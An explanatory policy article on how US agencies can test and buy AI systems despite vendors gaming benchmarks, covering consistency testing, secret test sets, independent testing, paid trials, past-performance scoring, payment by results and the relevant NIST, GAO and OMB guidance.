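Running each system once on each letter measures its accuracy but not its consistency. Princeton researchers raised this problem in comments on AI 800-2, draft guidance from the US standards institute, NIST. The draft covers automated benchmark tests of language models and agents, including how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents these practices as voluntary and acknowledges that such tests cannot meet every objective. NIST wrote the draft mainly for technical staff but also asked procurement specialists to comment.

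Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports the draft's structure but argues that accuracy alone is not enough. The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, repeating each task five times. Agents often succeeded at a task in one run and failed at it in another, and rewording a request without changing its meaning could also make an agent fail. Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary, and vendors have released newer models since.

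Suppose two systems each get 90 per cent of letters right. One always fails on handwritten letters, so caseworkers can handle those themselves. The other fails on a different tenth of the letters in each run, so someone has to check them all. NIST's draft discusses the number of runs mainly as a balance between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement.

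An agency with a fixed budget would do better to run most test items once and repeat a smaller group to measure consistency. Suppose it can grade 900 summaries of letters per vendor, accuracy is 85 per cent, and half of the variation in results comes from some letters being harder than others. A single run on 900 letters gives a standard error of 1.2 points, while five runs on each of 180 letters give 2.1. The agency should average the repeated runs, so that one lucky run does not determine a vendor's score.

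AI 800-3, a separate NIST publication, uses results from 22 models to show how to estimate the uncertainty in benchmark scores more precisely. Its intended readers include procurers. Another draft is closer to what the buying agency needs. It gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

### How a secret test wears out

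A vendor learns something about the test from each score it sees. Suppose the agency lets vendors submit revised systems and scores every version on the same 200 letters. For a system that is right 85 per cent of the time, the score has a standard error of about 2.5 points. If a vendor submits ten equally good versions, the best score will be about 4 points too high, and with 100 versions about 6 points. These are upper estimates, because versions of one system share many of their errors.

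A test stops being useful sooner when vendors get detailed feedback on their results. If the questions are yes-or-no, a vendor can work out the whole answer key by changing one answer at a time and seeing whether its score goes up or down. Summaries are harder to decode, but engineers who get a list of the letters their system got wrong can see exactly what to fix.

Makers of medical AI face the same problem when they want to reuse test data. In guidance quoted by the consultancy Innolitics, the US Food and Drug Administration says these makers should control their staff's access to results on individual cases, and may need a "firewall" between the test data and the developers. Innolitics estimates that collecting a new test set costs many teams $100,000 to $500,000.

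The benefits agency is in a better position because thousands of new letters arrive every week, and it pays only for preparing and grading them. It can use each batch for one competition, then release the letters, with personal details removed, as practice material for the next. If it has to reuse some letters, it should limit the number of submissions, report scores only to the nearest five points and mix in new letters each time. If a vendor does much better on the old letters than on the new ones and its rivals do not, it has probably learned the old ones.

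### Who runs the test, and on which version

A secret test still allows a good deal of gaming if vendors run it themselves. The agency, or a laboratory it hires, can instead test the version each vendor will supply, with the same instructions, tools and computing power that the bid price covers. This stops vendors from editing results by hand, choosing the best run or entering a prototype, but it can't undo earlier tuning to public benchmarks. A vendor that hosts its own model could also recognise the agency's test account and give it extra computing power, so the agency should later mix some test letters in with its ordinary post.

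These approaches mainly require expertise. Officials at all five agencies GAO reviewed said they had too little access to specialists such as data scientists. Those buying a system to help decide veterans' claims said this lack of access made it hard to write effective evaluation factors.

With a shared testing service, one team can test models for many agencies, which spreads the cost. GSA told GAO that it runs reliability tests on models for USAi, the chatbot platform it offers to federal agencies, before awarding multiyear contracts. But a general test won't show how well a model does a specific task, such as summarising claim letters. It may also attract more gaming than a single agency's test, because one more point on it could affect sales across the government. GAO describes the testing but has no evidence on whether it led to better choices.

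NIST (2026) has also started a voluntary testing programme, AITE, which runs models on hidden data inside a closed environment. The first three tasks involve image analysis. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST warns against reading too much into early results, which come from few tasks and datasets. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that the Pentagon move beyond vendor-led evaluations by running its own tests and continuing them after purchase. The proposal is not evidence that such tests work.

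### Demonstrations with unseen letters

In a live demonstration, evaluators can bring letters that the vendor has never seen and watch the system summarise them. The vendor can't choose the examples or correct the output, although it can still bring a version of the system made specially for the demonstration. M-25-22 recommends demonstrations and tests, where practicable, in conditions close to actual use, including on the agency's own network.

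Such a demonstration is cheap, and it shows whether the product exists, how fast it runs and whether caseworkers can follow it. But it covers too few letters to measure accuracy well. If two vendors each summarise 20 letters, a system that is right 85 per cent of the time will match or beat one that is right 95 per cent of the time in about one demonstration in five, even though its error rate is three times as high. A confident presenter may also sway evaluators. Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by scoring the demonstration only as pass or fail and basing the accuracy points on a larger test.

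### Paying several vendors for a trial

In a paid trial, two or more vendors do the real work for a few weeks. The agency could assign its incoming letters to the vendors at random and grade a sample of each vendor's summaries. It would also learn what a test on stored letters misses, such as how long caseworkers spend checking the summaries and whether they use the system.

GAO reports that officials running Maven, the military imagery programme, gave several AI vendors relatively small contracts to test their products before making larger purchases. This shows that the method is practical, but not that it led officials to choose a better vendor.

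Vendors know that the buyer is watching during a trial. A vendor can assign its best engineers, or run the model at a higher setting than it could afford over a full contract. The agency can reduce this by specifying the settings and level of support in the trial contract and requiring the same in the main one. A vendor willing to lose money on a six-week trial still has an advantage.

Suppose a trial with three vendors costs $150,000 in all and raises the chance of choosing the best system from 70 to 90 per cent. If the best system is worth $1m more than the alternative over the life of the contract, the trial gains $200,000 on average, which is more than it costs. If the difference is only $500,000, the average gain falls to $100,000 and the trial is not worth running. Paying the vendors also helps small firms that could not afford weeks of unpaid work. However, staff may get used to a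 system during the trial and resist switching to another.

OMB's memorandum on using AI makes trials easier to start by exempting small, short pilots from its minimum safeguards for high-impact AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. A federal agency's chief AI officer must approve the pilot, and the agency must still apply the safeguards where practicable.

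### Scoring past performance

A buyer can give points for how well a vendor did on earlier contracts. A vendor that wins a contract by gaming the scoring and then does poor work will have a worse record in the next competition. The Dutch job-placement agency got better results when it gave more weight to reputation, and there is also field evidence from Italy.

Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini (2016), in *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes*, studied a large Italian utility that had awarded contracts on price alone. The utility began scoring suppliers on safety and quality, and announced that the scores would count in later auctions. The share of checked requirements that suppliers met rose from about 25 to more than 80 per cent, with no significant overall increase in prices. This is strong evidence that vendors respond when their record affects later awards. But the evidence comes from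 one company that could send inspectors to check the work, and it shows improvement only in what they checked.

Scoring vendors on their past performance also favors established vendors over newcomers. Suppose the benefits agency gives past performance 20 of its 100 points and price 50, and each point is worth $30,000. If an established vendor earns 15 of the 20 points and a newcomer gets none, the newcomer must bid $450,000 less to make up the difference. If the agency starts newcomers at 12 points, the gap shrinks to $90,000.

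*Past performance and entry in procurement* (Butler et al., 2020) reports a laboratory experiment on whether rewarding past quality keeps newcomers out. Some ways of rewarding it did. But a rule that gave newcomers a high enough starting score encouraged them to enter, and quality rose without a higher cost to the buyer. The experiment suggests that the starting score matters more to newcomers than whether the buyer scores past performance at all. If the starting score is too generous, though, a vendor with a bad record could start again under a new name.

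For AI, it is also unclear whether the record reflects the vendor or the model it used. A vendor may have replaced its model since the last contract, and two vendors may use the same model with very different support. Records are more useful for judging whether a vendor fixes faults, meets deadlines and reports problems than for predicting how accurate its next system will be.

### Paying for results

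The agency can also hold back part of the payment until the system reaches a stated accuracy on real letters. A high score before the award is then worth less to a vendor that can't match it afterwards. This works only for qualities the agency can measure and enforce, and the vendor may start gaming the new measure. Firms that the Dutch agency paid entirely by results placed more people, but the whole gain was in shorter jobs.

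The amount at risk has to be large enough that a vendor can't expect to profit from lowering its computing setting after the award. Suppose the lower setting saves the vendor 10 cents a letter. At 5,000 letters a week, that is $26,000 a year. If the agency's checks have a 40 per cent chance of catching the change within the year, the vendor must stand to lose at least $65,000 for the average loss to match the savings.

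Vendors will charge more for bearing this risk, especially small ones that could lose money on an unlucky sample. M-25-22 encourages performance-based contracts but warns agencies to consider whether their measures match the outcomes they want and can establish the system's baseline performance. GAO found that Maven's officials were adding performance requirements before awarding follow-on contracts.

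### More than one winner

The agency could choose two vendors, give each half of the letters, and move work every quarter to whichever has been more accurate. Each vendor's share would then depend on its accuracy on real letters. Suppose ten percentage points of the work move each quarter and neither vendor's share can fall below 10 per cent. A vendor that was selected by gaming the benchmark and then loses every comparison would handle about 18 per cent of the letters over three years, rather than all of them as the only winner.

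The agency should assign letters at random, or one vendor may get the easy ones. It needs to keep the minimum share so that the weaker vendor's system stays in use and the comparison can continue. It also needs an absolute standard of accuracy, because two poor vendors could otherwise split the work with no pressure to improve. Having two vendors means two security reviews, two connections to the agency's other software and perhaps the loss of a bulk discount.

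The kind of usage pricing GSA chose for USAi makes it easier to move work to another vendor, since an agency does not pay for licences it has stopped using. M-25-22 requires contracts to protect the agency from dependence on one vendor, with terms such as help with handing over the work, or data and models that the agency can take elsewhere. Both measures make it more credible that a poor vendor will lose work, but they are not evidence that splitting an AI contract improves quality.

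### Retesting when the model changes

Vendors replace their models often, so a test before the award may be poor evidence of how well the system will work a year later. The agency can require notice of each new version, test it on a set of letters and refuse it if it does worse. This catches a vendor that won with an expensive model and then switched to a cheap one. This check can miss gradual changes that the vendor does not announce, so the agency should also grade a few live summaries every month.

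If the agency has saved and graded the old version's summaries, it doesn't need to keep that version running for the comparison. If the two versions disagree on only 6 letters in 100, and the new one is worse on 4 of the 6, about 1,200 letters are enough to detect the two-point drop with the same confidence and power as before. With separate letters for each version, the agency would need more than four times as many. The vendor may have kept the old letters, so some of the test letters should be new.

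An agency that wants to retest an AI system after buying it needs that right in the contract. Officials at the US disaster agency used an existing contract to buy an AI planning tool faster, then found that the contract did not let them require testing after the award. M-25-22 encourages agencies to make vendors either meet performance standards before releasing a new version or return to the old version if the new one fails.

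### What US agencies must do

Federal agencies must use some of these remedies, but most are only advice. M-25-22 applies to competitions that opened on or after 30 September 2025. It does not cover national security systems or common commercial products with AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests text.

| Remedy | In OMB's 2025 memoranda | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Test systems before award | Required "to the greatest extent practicable" | Benchmark experiments |
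| Use the agency's own data in independent tests | Required | Benchmark experiments |
| Keep those data from vendors | Recommended | Benchmark experiments |
| Demonstrations close to real use | Recommended where practicable | Reasoning only |
| Paid trials with several vendors | Optional | Officials' accounts |
| Score past performance | No specific AI rule | Field studies outside AI |
| Pay for results | Encouraged | Field studies outside AI, with some gaming |
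| Several winners | No specific AI rule | Reasoning only |
| Right to test during the contract | Required | Reasoning only |
| Standards for new versions | Encouraged | Reasoning only |

An agency can set aside the duty to test before award by deciding that a test is not practicable. GAO's summary of the memorandum lists such testing among the things agencies are "encouraged" to do. An agency may also let the vendor do the testing during the contract, but it must then monitor the testing closely and require results detailed enough for someone else to check or, if practicable, repeat.

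The rule is stricter for high-impact AI, which agencies must test before use. They had until April 2026 to document that they follow this and the other minimum safeguards, although a chief AI officer can waive them for a particular system. The stricter rule covers the benefits agency's software only if caseworkers decide claims mainly from the summaries.

OMB's 2024 guidance to federal agencies, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, recommended that agencies make sure, as appropriate, that vendors do not train directly on test data that developers may have seen. The guidance explained that a system trained this way could look accurate in tests and do worse in use.

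OMB's 2025 memorandum on using AI, which replaced the 2024 one, keeps that advice and encourages agencies, where practicable, to check for overfitting to known test data. M-25-22 has no such clause. The 2024 version was only a recommendation too, so agencies have lost little on this point. They lost more when M-25-22 replaced OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024) and dropped a provision on AI that affects people's rights or safety. That provision had told agencies to consider requiring vendors to disclose how far their test data overlapped with their training data.

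### Lessons that agencies did not record

Agencies could learn which of these remedies work by comparing their own purchases. GAO found in April 2026 that the Pentagon, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and GSA were not systematically collecting lessons from buying AI, because their policies did not require it. Officials at every agency GAO asked said they had to work out how to buy AI on their own.

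Veterans Affairs recorded no lessons when it retired its tool for spotting suicide risk, although it was buying several other AI systems for suicide prevention. The disaster agency found that its damage-assessment model had trouble distinguishing types of homes. It told the vendor but kept no record for other offices that might use the same contract.

All four departments accepted GAO's recommendation to require such records, and Homeland Security planned to change its guidance by July 2026. The records will go into a GSA database. OMB's memorandum limits access to the executive branch, so outside researchers will not be able to use the database to check whether vendors' pre-award scores matched their later work.
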